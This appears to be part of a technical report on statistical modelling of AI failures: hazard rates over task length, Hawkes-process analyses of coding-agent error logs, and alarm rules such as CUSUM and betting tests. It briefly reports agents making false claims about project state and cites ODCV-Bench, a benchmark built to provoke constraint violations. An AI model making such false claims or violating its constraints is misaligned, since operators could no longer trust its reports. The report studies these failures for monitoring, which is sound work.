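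An average daily pattern is not enough to tell triggering from a shared cause either. On September 18, 2007, the Federal Reserve set its interest rate at 4.75% when markets expected 5%, and trading in the futures jumped. A model with an average daily baseline would attribute much of that jump to trades triggering other trades. Filimonov and Sornette avoided this in their estimates by leaving out days with scheduled economic announcements. B's operator is in a better position, because the service's records show when somebody changed the model, the instructions or the index, and the baseline can change at those times.

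### Do agents get safer as a task goes on?

Differences between tasks can distort the hazard in the same way. The best-known data come from METR, which gives agents tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that agents' 80% time horizons are four to six times shorter.

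Ord found that a constant hazard per minute of human time fits these data roughly as well as METR's own curve (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025). Success would then have a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, METR reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

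In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A reanalysis had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The parameter s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises with t if κ is larger, and falls if κ is smaller. κ was about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time t doubles. Ord was convinced that the hazard isn't constant because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

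The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is worse than letting a single agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high initial failure rate. B's operator should avoid restarting conversations if B's hazard really fell during a conversation, but restarting might help if earlier errors made later ones more likely.

A falling curve does not show that any run becomes safer. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 an hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 an hour:

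| Hours of human time completed | Share of surviving runs on hard tasks | Overall hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.11 |

The overall hazard drops by four-fifths because the hard runs fail early and leave the easy ones. Ord wrote in a footnote to the 2025 paper that each task might have a constant hazard even if the combined data did not show it.

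Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how much the combined curve can reveal. Zhao's model gives each task its own difficulty Z, so the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = exp(−Z·(t/s)^k),

where k describes how the hazard changes within a task. METR's curve has a slope, β, that describes how quickly success declines with length (this β is not the decay rate of a Hawkes kernel). Zhao proved that suitable differences in difficulty can produce the same curve from any k at or above β. A curve with β = 0.8 is therefore compatible with a falling, a constant or a rising hazard, and no amount of further data of the same kind would narrow this down. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, close to the 0.6 that had convinced Ord.

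Running the same task twice adds the missing information. If two runs are independent given the task, the chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z·(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k),

which is the chance of one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, two successes on one-hour tasks are as likely as one success on two-hour tasks. With k = 2, they are as likely as one success on tasks of 1.41 hours. These are the results for tasks at the 50% horizon when β is 0.8:

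| Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% |

A hazard that rises within tasks would make the overall curve steeper, so tasks must differ more in difficulty to produce the same curve. Two runs of the same task would then have the same outcome more often.

Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, the first with 170 tasks and 41,629 runs and the second with 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. Zhao estimated 1/k, so a value below 1 means a rising hazard. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs provide no evidence of a falling hazard. In the first release, the intervals for the five strongest models all lay entirely below 1. The estimate for GPT-5 was 0.30 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.54).

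Those five intervals come only from pairs of runs in different batches. Zhao divided the runs into batches wherever there was a gap of at least an hour between starting times. Runs launched together may hit the same server fault, and their agreement would then look like a rising hazard. The later release gives weaker support. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those five had intervals below 1. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that METR had timed with human workers, none of the ten models had an interval below 1.

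Even a firm estimate of k above 1 would have two possible explanations. The hazard may rise during a run, as it would if errors compounded, or a task that takes a human twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent from the first minute. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* develops a similar idea, treating length as a measure of difficulty, and finds that this explains the data about as well as a constant hazard. METR's data cannot distinguish between the two explanations because no task appears at more than one length. Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several points, running each version repeatedly, and planting errors in some runs.

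Zhao proves that the curve alone cannot show a falling hazard. The finding that hazards rise is less secure because it depends on several assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify, including that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

### What each remedy rules out

An operator can remove some rival explanations by adding information to the model and others only by changing what happens to the system.

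| Remedy | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record more about each request, such as its topic and the model version | Shared causes that the log records | Shared causes that it does not |
| Give each session its own failure rate | Lasting differences between sessions | Conditions that change during a session |
| Run the same task many times | Differences in difficulty between tasks | An unlucky early choice that makes the rest of a run harder |
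| Clear context or memory at random | Difficulty, traffic and outside faults | Effects of losing useful information |
| Inject errors | Any common cause of the first error and later ones | Whether natural errors have the same effect |
| Isolate some agents from shared channels | Spread through the channels cut | Spread through other channels |

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to add recorded information to a step-by-step model. It analyzes the step, out of 20, at which an agent first ends the exchange by making a claim. If h(t) is the chance of this at step t, given that it has not happened yet, the model is

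log(h(t)/(1 − h(t))) = α_t + X·b,

where α_t allows each step its own risk, X lists the conditions of the run, and b gives their effects. B's operator could use the same form for failures and add a term for earlier failures in the conversation. If that term shrinks once topic and model version are in X, those explain part of the clustering. The operator should leave out anything that a failure can itself change, such as the number of times a customer asks again. Including it would remove real triggering from the estimate along with the spurious part.

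Estimating a separate failure rate for each session accounts for differences between sessions that the log doesn't record, but it can hide real triggering when sessions are short. Suppose every step fails half the time, independently, in sessions of three steps. If the operator calculates how often a failure is directly followed by another in each session, then averages over the sessions, the expected result is 5/12 rather than 1/2, so a failure would seem to make another less likely. Treating the session rates as random draws from one distribution avoids this bias, provided that the distribution is right. Neither method can account for drift of the kind Heckman found, such as a customer becoming angrier during a conversation for reasons unrelated to the failures.

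An operator who runs a task repeatedly can compare a run that has just failed with other runs at the same step. If 40% of runs fail at step 12 regardless of what happened at step 11, step 12 itself is hard. Spreading the runs over several days also prevents one outage from affecting them all.

The operator can test for triggering directly with randomized clearing. Whenever the detector flags a failure in a conversation, B's software could randomly keep or remove the wrong reply in the text that the model receives next. A stale index or a difficult customer is equally likely in both groups, so a later difference in failures must come from the removal. Removing text also shortens the input, which can change accuracy by itself. To check for this, the operator could remove a correct reply of similar length in a third group.

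Suppose that, in such a trial, a further failure follows in 30% of conversations that keep the wrong reply and in 20% of those where it is removed. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the operator would need about 290 conversations in each group, which is close to a month of B's failures in total.

Injecting errors gives an answer faster, because the operator doesn't have to wait for failures. The experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues, described earlier, used this method. B's operator should inject errors only into a test copy, since real customers would act on them. The operator should take the errors from real failures in the log, because an invented error might be so obvious that the model corrects it, or so odd that it confuses the model more than a natural one would.

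To test whether failures spread between customers, the operator could randomly split customers into two groups and give each group its own store of case summaries. A wrong summary could then affect only the group whose store contains it, while a bad instruction or a stale index would affect both groups on the same day.

The correlation between the two groups' daily counts would be 0.71 if shared causes produced all the clustering, and zero if triggering did. B's daily count has a variance of 179, of which 30 would remain with a constant rate and no triggering. If shared causes produced the other 149, each group would receive half of every change in the rate, and so a quarter of that variance, or 37. Chance would add 15, giving each group a variance of 52, and the correlation would be 37/52, or 0.71. A month of daily counts should be enough to distinguish the two extremes, but not to measure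 a mixture precisely.

A correlation near zero would not show that the summaries caused the clustering, because errors that trigger one another within a conversation also stay inside one group. A third group with no stored summaries would help distinguish the two explanations. If its failures clustered just as much, the triggering would be happening within conversations, and deleting summaries would not help.

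## What self-exciting models have found in AI failure data

Splitting customers or clearing context at random requires control over a live system. Yan and colleagues had only archived logs, so they asked the narrower question of whether the timing of an agent's earlier errors improves a forecast of its next ones.

### Coding agents on GitHub

Their main dataset, AgentLogs, contains records of coding agents working on GitHub. The researchers searched five repositories for action errors, which are invalid actions, and state errors, which are false claims about the project. One agent made both. At 5.3 minutes it tried to read a script through the wrong path, although an earlier search had located the file. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code containing that step. Readers cannot tell from the log whether the two errors were related.

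The data cover 163 sessions with 50 action errors and 111 state errors. Yan and colleagues tested their models on 78 later sessions, which contained 52 of the errors. The Hawkes model differed from the baseline Poisson model only in that its error rate depended on past errors.

The Hawkes model's log-likelihood was 10.0 nats higher for the timing of errors (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6) and 15.3 nats higher for timing and type together (6.1 to 25.2). A gain of one nat (a natural-log unit) means the observed data are about 2.7 times as probable under the model, so a gain of 10 nats means they are about 22,000 times as probable.

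That factor is less impressive than it looks because it accumulates over 52 errors. The timing gain is 0.19 nats per error, which makes each error about 21% more probable under the model, on average. By comparison, a Hawkes model with assistant B's true parameters would gain roughly 0.25 nats per failure over the best constant rate.

Much of the evidence comes from eight of the 78 test sessions. Of the other 70, 49 had no errors and 21 had one. The eight sessions contained all 23 errors that came after an earlier error in the same session. Since the model's memory starts empty in each session, it could help predict only those 23.

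### Was the agent even working?

Session time in AgentLogs runs from creation to completion, including setup and idle time. The 163 sessions total 1,438,589 minutes, an average of about 8,800 minutes (six days) each. The model's longest memory timescale is 3.2 minutes.

Agents presumably spent most of those six days waiting. A recent error therefore shows both that the agent made a mistake and that it was working a moment ago. Knowing that the agent was recently working would improve the forecast by itself, since an idle agent makes no errors. In the earlier example, the office assistant's idle nights likewise made its regular failures look clustered.

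The Poisson model has no measure of activity, such as the number of actions in the last few minutes. It does include session age, which helps if agents do most of their work early on. The published scores suggest that the model predicted the timing of errors much better than a constant rate of one error every 8,900 minutes would. Its timing score for the 52 test errors was −183. If it predicted about the right number of errors in total, the logarithms of its rates at the moments of the errors add up to −183 + 52 = −131. Their average is −2.52, which corresponds to one error every 12 minutes. The model must therefore have concentrated its predictions in a small part of the recorded time. Session age is the most likely reason, though differences between repositories may have contributed.

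Session age is much less useful when an agent stops and starts again. Suppose an agent works for twenty minutes, a reviewer comments three days later, and the agent works for another twenty minutes, making two unrelated errors two minutes apart. By then the Poisson model's rate might have fallen to one error in 10,000 minutes. If the first error raises the self-exciting model's rate to one in ten minutes, that model gains log(1,000) = 6.9 nats on the second error, minus a few tenths for the expected number of follow-up errors. The gain from two such pairs would exceed the entire timing gain of 10.0 nats, even though no error triggered another.

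The paper gives no breakdown by session that would show whether this happened. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that changing activity, missing records and hidden differences in difficulty can all produce clustering. Their logs record each action, so they could test for the effect of changing activity by refitting the model with time measured in actions, or by adding recent activity to both models. If most of the gain disappeared, it would mainly have reflected when the agent was active.

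The gain also does not show which errors make others more likely. Some of the memory weights may be negative, and the paper does not report their fitted values for AgentLogs. The modeled rate never falls below its baseline, so the memory must predict extra errors at some point after an earlier one. But readers cannot tell how long the effect lasts, whether false claims lead to invalid actions or the reverse, or what the branching ratio is.

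### How firm is the AgentLogs result?

The researchers had first used a smaller test set of 26 sessions with 20 errors, where the timing gain was only 1.9 nats (95% interval −2.1 to 6.5). They then moved 52 sessions from the training data to the test data and refitted everything. This gave them more errors to predict, but they had already explored these sessions, and the penalty setting used for the headline figures was a candidate from that earlier work. The published intervals do not account for this or for possible mistakes in the error labels.

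The gain for timing and type together was positive in four of the five repositories. It was 6.1 nats for Microsoft's Azure SDK, 4.5 for Elasticsearch, 4.3 for EduMIPS64, a processor simulator, and 0.7 for a fourth repository. It was −0.2 for the fifth, c:geo, whose training data contained no action errors.

The effect of how sessions were selected is harder to assess. The researchers excluded a whole session if they could not decide whether a particular action or claim in it was wrong. Only 86 of the 209 sessions they reviewed in the latest round qualified. The excluded sessions may well have been more confused, and their errors could be more or less clustered than those in the rest.

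An operator would also have less information than the model used, because the researchers dated each error to the moment the agent made it, even when the evidence that it was an error appeared later. An error's effect decays with a timescale of 3.2 minutes, so if confirming the error takes ten minutes, 96% of its effect is gone by then. The result is about predicting errors in hindsight, and Yan and colleagues call it exploratory. They also study when a person should take over from an agent, but in a simulation where they specify how errors trigger later ones.

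### Counting decisions instead of minutes

The second dataset, published transcripts from ODCV-Bench, avoids the problem of idle time. The benchmark gives agents multi-step tasks whose objectives conflict with their constraints. The transcripts do not record when each step happened, so Yan and colleagues counted decisions instead of measuring time. They asked whether an agent's failures made another failure more likely in its next few decisions.

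A failure here is a technical mistake, such as leaving out a required argument or calling a tool that does not exist. In one run, the agent's first decision was to open a command line without giving it a command. Because these mistakes differ from the constraint violations the benchmark was built to provoke, the result provides little evidence about whether one unsafe choice leads to another. The researchers used rules to assign the labels and spot-checked 31 of the positive ones.

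| | AgentLogs | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Minutes | Decisions |
| Data | 163 sessions, 161 errors | 950 runs, 9,017 scored decisions, 270 failures |
| Test data | 78 later sessions, 52 errors | Every run, scored by a model fitted without it |
| Test failures that followed another in the same session or run | 23 | 111 |
| Gain from memory | 10.0 nats for timing | 38.1 nats, or 4.2 per 1,000 decisions |
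| 90% interval | 3.0 to 17.6 | 1.9 to 7.0 per 1,000 decisions |
| Gain per failure | 0.19 nats | 0.14 nats |

The two gains per failure are similar, but the scores measure different things, so the similarity may mean little.

The ODCV-Bench clock does not count the time between decisions, so a three-day pause has no effect on it. The forecasting model without memory also took as inputs the number of tool calls in each decision, how far the run had progressed, which AI model was acting and which scenario it faced, so recent failures could not improve the forecast merely by indicating that the agent was busy.

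The paper reports the fitted weights for this dataset. The weight on the shortest memory is negative, but the combined effect of a failure is positive at every later decision. For a decision with one tool call and a 3% chance of failure, the fitted weights raise that chance to 10% if the previous decision failed. If no further failure occurs, the chance is about 7% at the next decision and 5% at the one after. Summed over all later decisions, one failure adds about 0.17 to the fitted failure rate. Yan and colleagues warn against reading the weights as branching ratios, and they used a strong penalty that pulls the weights towards zero.

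The rise from 3% to 10% is much smaller than the one Rahman and colleagues found after a wrong step in software engineering, from 3.0% to 40.4%. The studies count different mistakes, and the larger rise is partly due to differences in difficulty between runs.

Difficulty may also explain part of the ODCV-Bench gain. Memory improved the score by 38.1 nats on unseen runs, but by only 12.2 on the data used to fit the models. An extra term usually helps more on the data used to fit it. Here, the model without memory lost 105 nats on unseen combinations of agent and scenario, while the model with memory lost 79. This is probably because the first few failures in a run show that the scenario is hard for that agent, which the model without memory can learn only from fitting data on that combination. That information is useful for forecasting, but it reflects a difference between runs rather than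 one failure triggering another.

Failures within a run could also share a cause. The researchers note that some failures may originate in the environment. Calling a program that is not installed counts as a failure, for example, so an agent that needs the missing program three times could fail three times for the same reason.

### Faults injected into a simulated car

Pan and colleagues injected faults into the perception system of a simulated self-driving car, so they knew when and where each fault began. The system records the car's surroundings with cameras and a laser scanner (lidar). One detector searches the images for objects, another searches the lidar data, and a final module computes the objects' positions.

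Pan and colleagues call an error primary if a module fails by itself, for instance by missing a car in a clear image, and propagated if bad input from an earlier stage caused it. Public datasets tend to cover either a single module or the whole vehicle, so nobody can use them to trace an error from one stage to the next.

The model gives each module a constant rate of primary errors. Every error in the preceding stage raises the module's error rate by an amount that decays exponentially. A module's own errors do not raise its rate, so the model is simpler than the one for B. The first version, from 2022, allowed one module per stage, and a 2024 version allowed several in parallel.

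The newest version speeds up the fitting by cutting the record into pieces, which loses some of the triggering. In a test on artificial events, each upstream error triggered 0.3 downstream errors on average. The standard method estimated 0.295, while the faster method estimated 0.28 with pieces 50 time units long and 0.25 with pieces 10 units long.

In the driving experiment, the researchers' software intercepted messages between modules and corrupted them by adding noise to images or deleting points from the laser data. The researchers set the fault probability to match published results for bad weather. It was 60% for both detectors in fog, and 40% for the image detector and 25% for the laser detector in snow. They then counted the objects that the final module failed to locate.

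The researchers ran each of seven conditions thirty times, for 200 seconds per run. They fitted the models to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. The competing models were a constant-rate Poisson process and two processes whose rate follows a smooth curve over time. None of them used information about upstream errors.

All the models were about equally accurate when the faults continued throughout the run, but the propagation model was clearly more accurate when the faults came only between 50 and 100 seconds and between 150 and 200 seconds. The paper shows the sizes of the errors only in a chart.

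The timing of the faults almost guaranteed this second result. The last 20 seconds fall entirely within a faulty period, while the constant-rate model averages over 80 faulty seconds and 100 normal ones. If errors occurred only in the faulty seconds, it would predict 80/180, or 44%, of the errors that occurred in the last 20 seconds. Repeating the count from the previous 20 seconds would probably have worked well too. The comparison shows that upstream errors are a good sign of current conditions, but it offers little support for this model of how errors spread.

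The injected faults affected only the detectors, so any extra errors in the final module must have come through them. Comparing the final module's errors with and without faults would measure propagation directly, without a Hawkes process. Pan and colleagues compare forecasts instead, and they say the method still needs testing on data from real vehicles.

### Seven years of outages

Larger datasets exist, but forecasters have often reduced each month's data to a single number. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, studied seven years of production outages in machine-learning services with billions of users. The failures were service outages, with causes such as faulty data, experiments and migrations, rather than wrong answers from a model.

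Yim compared four ways to forecast the next month's total. The simplest repeats last month's figure. A moving average takes the mean of several recent months. An autoregressive model fits a separate weight to each recent month. The fourth, TimesFM, is a neural network that its developers had already trained on many other time series. The table gives the average error of each method, in thousandths of the seven-year total, with the number of past months that worked best:

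| Forecast | Six test years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Last month repeated | 2.59 | 2.05 |
| Moving average | 2.12 | 1.33 |
| Autoregressive | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| TimesFM | 2.09 | 1.52 |

TimesFM did slightly better than the moving average over the six years, mainly because it adapted faster to the large swings near the start. Once the counts had settled, the moving average's error was 13% lower than TimesFM's.

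Of the four models, the autoregressive one is closest to a self-exciting model, because a bad month can raise its forecast for the next. Over six years, it did slightly worse than repeating the previous month's figure. According to Yim, it tended to predict that a spike would keep growing after the spike had ended. Bursts of outages therefore seem to have carried over very little from one month to the next.

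That does not rule out triggering over shorter periods. If a rushed repair breaks something else, the second outage will probably come within hours or days and fall in the same monthly total as the first. Yim had daily and weekly counts but forecast from the monthly ones, and did not fit a self-exciting model or test for triggering.

Monthly forecasts can still help with planning. For outages caused by experiments, the autoregressive model's prediction of the whole seventh year was never more than 6% off, even twelve months ahead. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the model used the number of past months that worked best over a period that included the seventh year. The other two methods were up to 8% and 9% off.

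### Public incidents as an epidemic

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used disease surveillance methods and records from the AI Incident Database to try to classify each kind of AI incident into phases such as "rare" or "rapid expansion".

They combined three methods. An exposure offset makes the expected number of incidents proportional to use, such as miles driven. A hidden Markov model represents each month as being in one of several unseen states, each with its own typical level of incidents, and estimates the states from the counts. A change-point method splits the series wherever a shift in the average improves the fit by more than a set penalty.

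The researchers used self-driving cars to check the results, because California requires companies to report every collision within ten days. The database had 75 incidents over 128 months, and 57% of the months had none. They classified the months in the database and the collision reports separately, then compared the phases over 85 months, although the dates they give for this period cover only 74. The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. After correcting for chance, the agreement was 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

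Shifting one series to allow for late reporting raised the correlation only from 0.12 to at most 0.20. The change-point method found three changes in the database and five in the official reports, and only two of them coincided. These results support the earlier warning that a Hawkes process fitted to press-based records might reveal almost nothing about how collisions follow one another.

The evidence for the hidden states is also weak. Abraham and colleagues chose six states because they had defined six phases, and a series with zero to four incidents a month contains too little information to confirm that number. In their exposure analysis, the estimated rate of incidents per million miles fell while the raw count stayed flat, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

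For deepfakes, there is no official record to compare with. The researchers used 296 incidents, estimated exposure from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, and measured media attention with Google searches. After adjusting for both, they found a lasting rise from March 2022, although the raw counts surged only in 2023. The date held up when they varied how quickly a project's popularity faded. But every variation used GitHub popularity to represent use, and people who run deepfake scams may use other tools.

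The main analysis contains no self-exciting term and no test of triggering. Its model for deepfakes uses the negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary far more than Poisson counts. At the average of 2.9 incidents a month, the variance would be about 5.3 times the mean. The model treats this extra variation as noise, but the accident studies showed that a negative binomial distribution can come from either triggering or differences in risk.

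A hidden Markov model is an alternative to the Hawkes process in which incidents cluster because the system stays in a bad state for a while, even though no incident affects another. None of these four studies reports fitting both models to the same failures and comparing their forecasts. AgentLogs would be a good place to start, using a model with two hidden states, one for a working agent and one for an idle agent. If that model predicted the 52 test errors as well as the Hawkes model did, past errors would have added nothing to the forecasts beyond indicating whether the agent was working.

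## Setting alarms on a stream with memory

Even with a good model of failures, an operator has to decide when the log looks bad enough to interrupt somebody. An alarm is a fixed rule for deciding this each time the log grows. Two numbers measure how well it works: the average run length, which is the mean time until the alarm sounds when nothing has changed, and the detection delay, which is the time from a real change to the alarm. Requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds lengthens both.

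Whether an alarm is false depends on what the operator wants to detect. Suppose assistant B's operator sets an alarm to sound whenever the intensity exceeds three failures an hour. On the working day at the start of this report, it would have sounded at 13:31, when the third failure of the afternoon raised the intensity to 3.17. Such bursts are normal for B, so nothing about it had changed. The alarm would still have been useful to a reviewer who was about to fall behind, but it would have been a false alarm for an engineer looking for a new fault.

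The engineer needs an alarm for a change in B's parameters, and has to choose which one:

| | B today | Higher baseline | Higher branching ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate μ, per hour | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Branching ratio n | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.667 |
| Failures per day | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| Clusters per day | 12 | 14.4 | 12 |
| Mean cluster size | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

A chart of daily totals does not show the difference between the last two columns. A higher baseline suggests that B has started making a new kind of mistake. A higher branching ratio suggests that its mistakes now spread further, for instance because more conversations draw on stored case summaries.

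### Adding up small excesses

The simplest alarm, a Shewhart chart, compares each new count with fixed limits and ignores earlier counts. The limit of 46 failures a day discussed earlier was one. Such a chart is slow to detect a small, lasting change, because each day looks ordinary by itself. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence instead:

S_new = max(0, S_old + evidence).

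The evidence is the logarithm of how many times more probable the latest data are under the changed model than under the old one. It is negative when the data are more probable under the old model. The floor at zero prevents a long good period from building up a negative total that would delay the alarm for a later fault.

For independent failures, the rule reduces to counting. For example, to detect a rise from 30 to 36 failures a day, the rule adds log(36/30) = 0.182 for each failure and subtracts 36 − 30 = 6 spread evenly over each day. Dividing everything by 0.182 gives a chart that rises by 1 at each failure, falls by 32.9 over a day and never goes below zero. With the alarm limit at 30, a Poisson process with 30 failures a day would cause a false alarm about once in 460 days. If the rate rose to 36, the alarm would sound after about eight days.

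On B's log, the same chart would sound a false alarm roughly every eight or nine days. B's failures come in clusters, so a few large clusters in the same week can push the chart over its limit. To get back to one false alarm in 460 days, the operator would have to raise the limit from 30 to about 130, and a real rise to 36 a day would then take about a month to detect. (The figures for B are approximations that treat each cluster as arriving all at once.)

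### A CUSUM for self-exciting failures

A better solution is to calculate the evidence from a model that accounts for clusters. *Sequential Change-Point Detection for Mutually Exciting Point Processes* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) develops a CUSUM that can detect a change from a Poisson process to a Hawkes process, or from one Hawkes process to another.

Suppose B's failures were once independent, at a constant 0.5 an hour, and the operator then switched on the case summaries. The operator wants to know whether failures have begun to trigger one another, as they would under B's current parameters. At each failure, the log-likelihood ratio rises by the logarithm of the Hawkes intensity divided by 0.5. Between failures, it falls by the number of extra failures that the Hawkes model predicts. These are the values for failures at 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 6.0 hours:

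| Moment | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Just after the failure at 1.0 | 0 |
| Just before the failure at 1.2 | −0.20 |
| Just after it | 0.76 |
| Just before the failure at 1.5 | 0.31 |
| Just after it | 1.47 |
| Just before the failure at 6.0 | 0.32 |
| Just after it | 0.32 |

The failure at 1.5 hours adds log(1.6/0.5) = 1.16. Over the next 4.5 hours, the Hawkes model predicts 1.15 extra failures and none occur, which cancels nearly all of that gain. The failure at 6.0 hours adds almost nothing, because the Hawkes intensity has returned to 0.5 by then and both models predict the same rate.

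The ordinary update rule would be wrong in the second row, where the ratio is −0.20. It would reset the chart to zero and start again after the failure at 1.0, but that failure is why the Hawkes model gives a higher chance of another at 1.2. A comparison that starts after 1.0 gains nothing at 1.2, while the one that starts at time zero jumps to 0.76. The software therefore has to keep a separate total for each time the change might have happened and use the largest.

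Wang and colleagues prove that the only times worth checking as possible change points are the start of the log and the moments just after a failure. In their setup, the changed process starts without a history, so until its first failure, its expected failure rate is no higher than the old process's. A gap without failures can therefore only count as evidence for the change, so it is best to include the whole gap.

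This still leaves one total for every past failure. Wang and colleagues limit the number by cutting off the kernel, so that a failure has no effect after a fixed time. Possible change times older than the cutoff all gain the same evidence from each new failure, so of these the software needs to keep only the one with the highest total. In their example, a cutoff at 1/β kept 63.2% of each failure's effect and distorted the chart enough to risk a false alarm, while a cutoff at 2/β kept 86.5% and made little difference. For B, these cutoffs would be 30 minutes and one hour.

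### Choosing the limit

Wang and colleagues also prove that with a high limit b, the expected number of failures before a false alarm is at least about e^b/2. With b = 10, that is about 11,000 failures, or a year of B's log. The bound is conservative, so an operator could simulate the old model to find a lower limit with the same average run length.

They expect the detection delay to be about b/I, where I is the average evidence gained per hour after the change, but they have not fully proved this. For I, they give an approximation that uses only the mean rates before and after the change, λ̄₀ and λ̄₁:

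I = λ̄₁·log(λ̄₁/λ̄₀) − (λ̄₁ − λ̄₀).

If B's failures change from independent ones at 0.5 an hour to clustered ones at 1.25 an hour, I is 0.395. A limit of 9.1 guarantees about a year's worth of failures at the old rate before a false alarm, and the expected delay in detecting the change is about 23 hours.

The same formula greatly underestimates the delay when failures were already clustered. If B's branching ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.667, the mean rate goes from 1.25 to 1.5 failures an hour, the formula gives I = 0.0235, and a limit of 10 implies a delay of about 18 days. The formula assumes that the old model always predicts 1.25 failures an hour, but the model's forecast rises after each failure and so already accounts for most of the follow-up failures. Calculated from the full intensities, I is at most 0.0056, and the delay is at least 75 days. An operator may therefore need months to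 detect that each failure triggers slightly more failures than before, even though they can detect within a day that failures have begun to trigger one another.

### When the change is unknown

A CUSUM requires a guess about what the process will look like after the change. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with two methods that don't need one. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) refits the parameters in a sliding window and measures how much better the new parameters fit the data in that window than the old ones do. The score test measures the slope of the likelihood at the old parameters, which should be close to zero if those parameters are still right.

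They simulated networks of 8 and 100 nodes, where each node could stand for one agent in a group. The CUSUM with the correct guess detected changes fastest at a given average run length, followed by the score test and the GLR. All three were faster than a Shewhart chart of total events. These are the running times for 50,000 units of simulated time:

| Method | 8 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
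| CUSUM | 1.5 s | 1.3 s |
| Score test | 3.0 s | 12.7 s |
| GLR | 37.1 s | 54.9 s |
| Shewhart | 0.05 s | 0.03 s |

The CUSUM still did best when the guessed effects were half or twice their true size, or when the guess included some wrong links between nodes. It failed when the change occurred on entirely different links from those guessed. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the guess to the smallest change worth detecting, or running several charts for different kinds of change.

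The CUSUM also needs a good estimate of the old parameters. In a simulation of 80 neurons, estimation errors made it drift upwards before anything had changed, which would have caused constant false alarms. The researchers subtracted 0.2 from each update to stop the drift. An operator can check for such drift by running the chart on a past period without known changes.

The method has also worked on real orders at a furniture company. Yamin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Online Detection Of Supply Chain Network Disruptions Using Sequential Change-Point Detection*, fitted a Hawkes process to a year of desk orders and tried two guesses about how orders would change, a doubled baseline and a halved one. With the doubled baseline, the method detected the surge in orders after March 2020, both nationally (about 40 orders a day) and in California (3.5 a day). In California, the GLR rose only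 a little above its earlier peaks, while the CUSUM rose far above its own. However, the researchers already knew that demand had surged when they judged which guess worked. They recommend the GLR for completely unexpected changes.

### Betting against a limit on risk

All of these charts depend on a model of how failures cluster. A betting test needs only a limit on risk. The operator claims that the chance of a failure, given everything recorded so far, never exceeds ε. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this claim at each step:

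K_t = K_(t−1)·(1 + c_t·(Y_t − ε)).

Y_t is 1 if step t fails and 0 otherwise. Before seeing the outcome, the gambler chooses a stake c_t from 0 to 1/ε, which can depend on the whole history. If the claim is true, no bet has a positive expected profit.

Ville's inequality, which *CITE* (2026) states for a non-negative process that starts at no more than 1 and never has an expected gain, limits how lucky the gambler can be:

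P(K_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the claim is true, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The operator can check the capital after every reply without weakening this guarantee. Failures may depend on one another in any way, as long as the chance that the next reply fails never exceeds ε.

A burst can break that condition even when the long-run average is acceptable. In Rahman and colleagues' software-engineering runs, 4.8% of steps were wrong overall, but 40.4% were wrong after a wrong step. An agent with those rates stays under a 5% limit on average but far exceeds it after every mistake. B fails on 0.5% of replies on average, but at 250 replies an hour, its chance of failing was about 1.3% per reply just after 13:31. A gambler who knew B's parameters could bet only at such moments, and the gambler's capital would eventually pass any alarm threshold even though B had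 not changed. The alarm would correctly show that B's risk sometimes exceeds 0.5%, but it would not be evidence that B's average risk does.

To ignore ordinary bursts, an operator has to set ε above the risk during those bursts, but the test then cannot detect a small rise in the average risk. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) recommends betting methods for agents because each step depends on earlier context, but warns that these methods give wider intervals.

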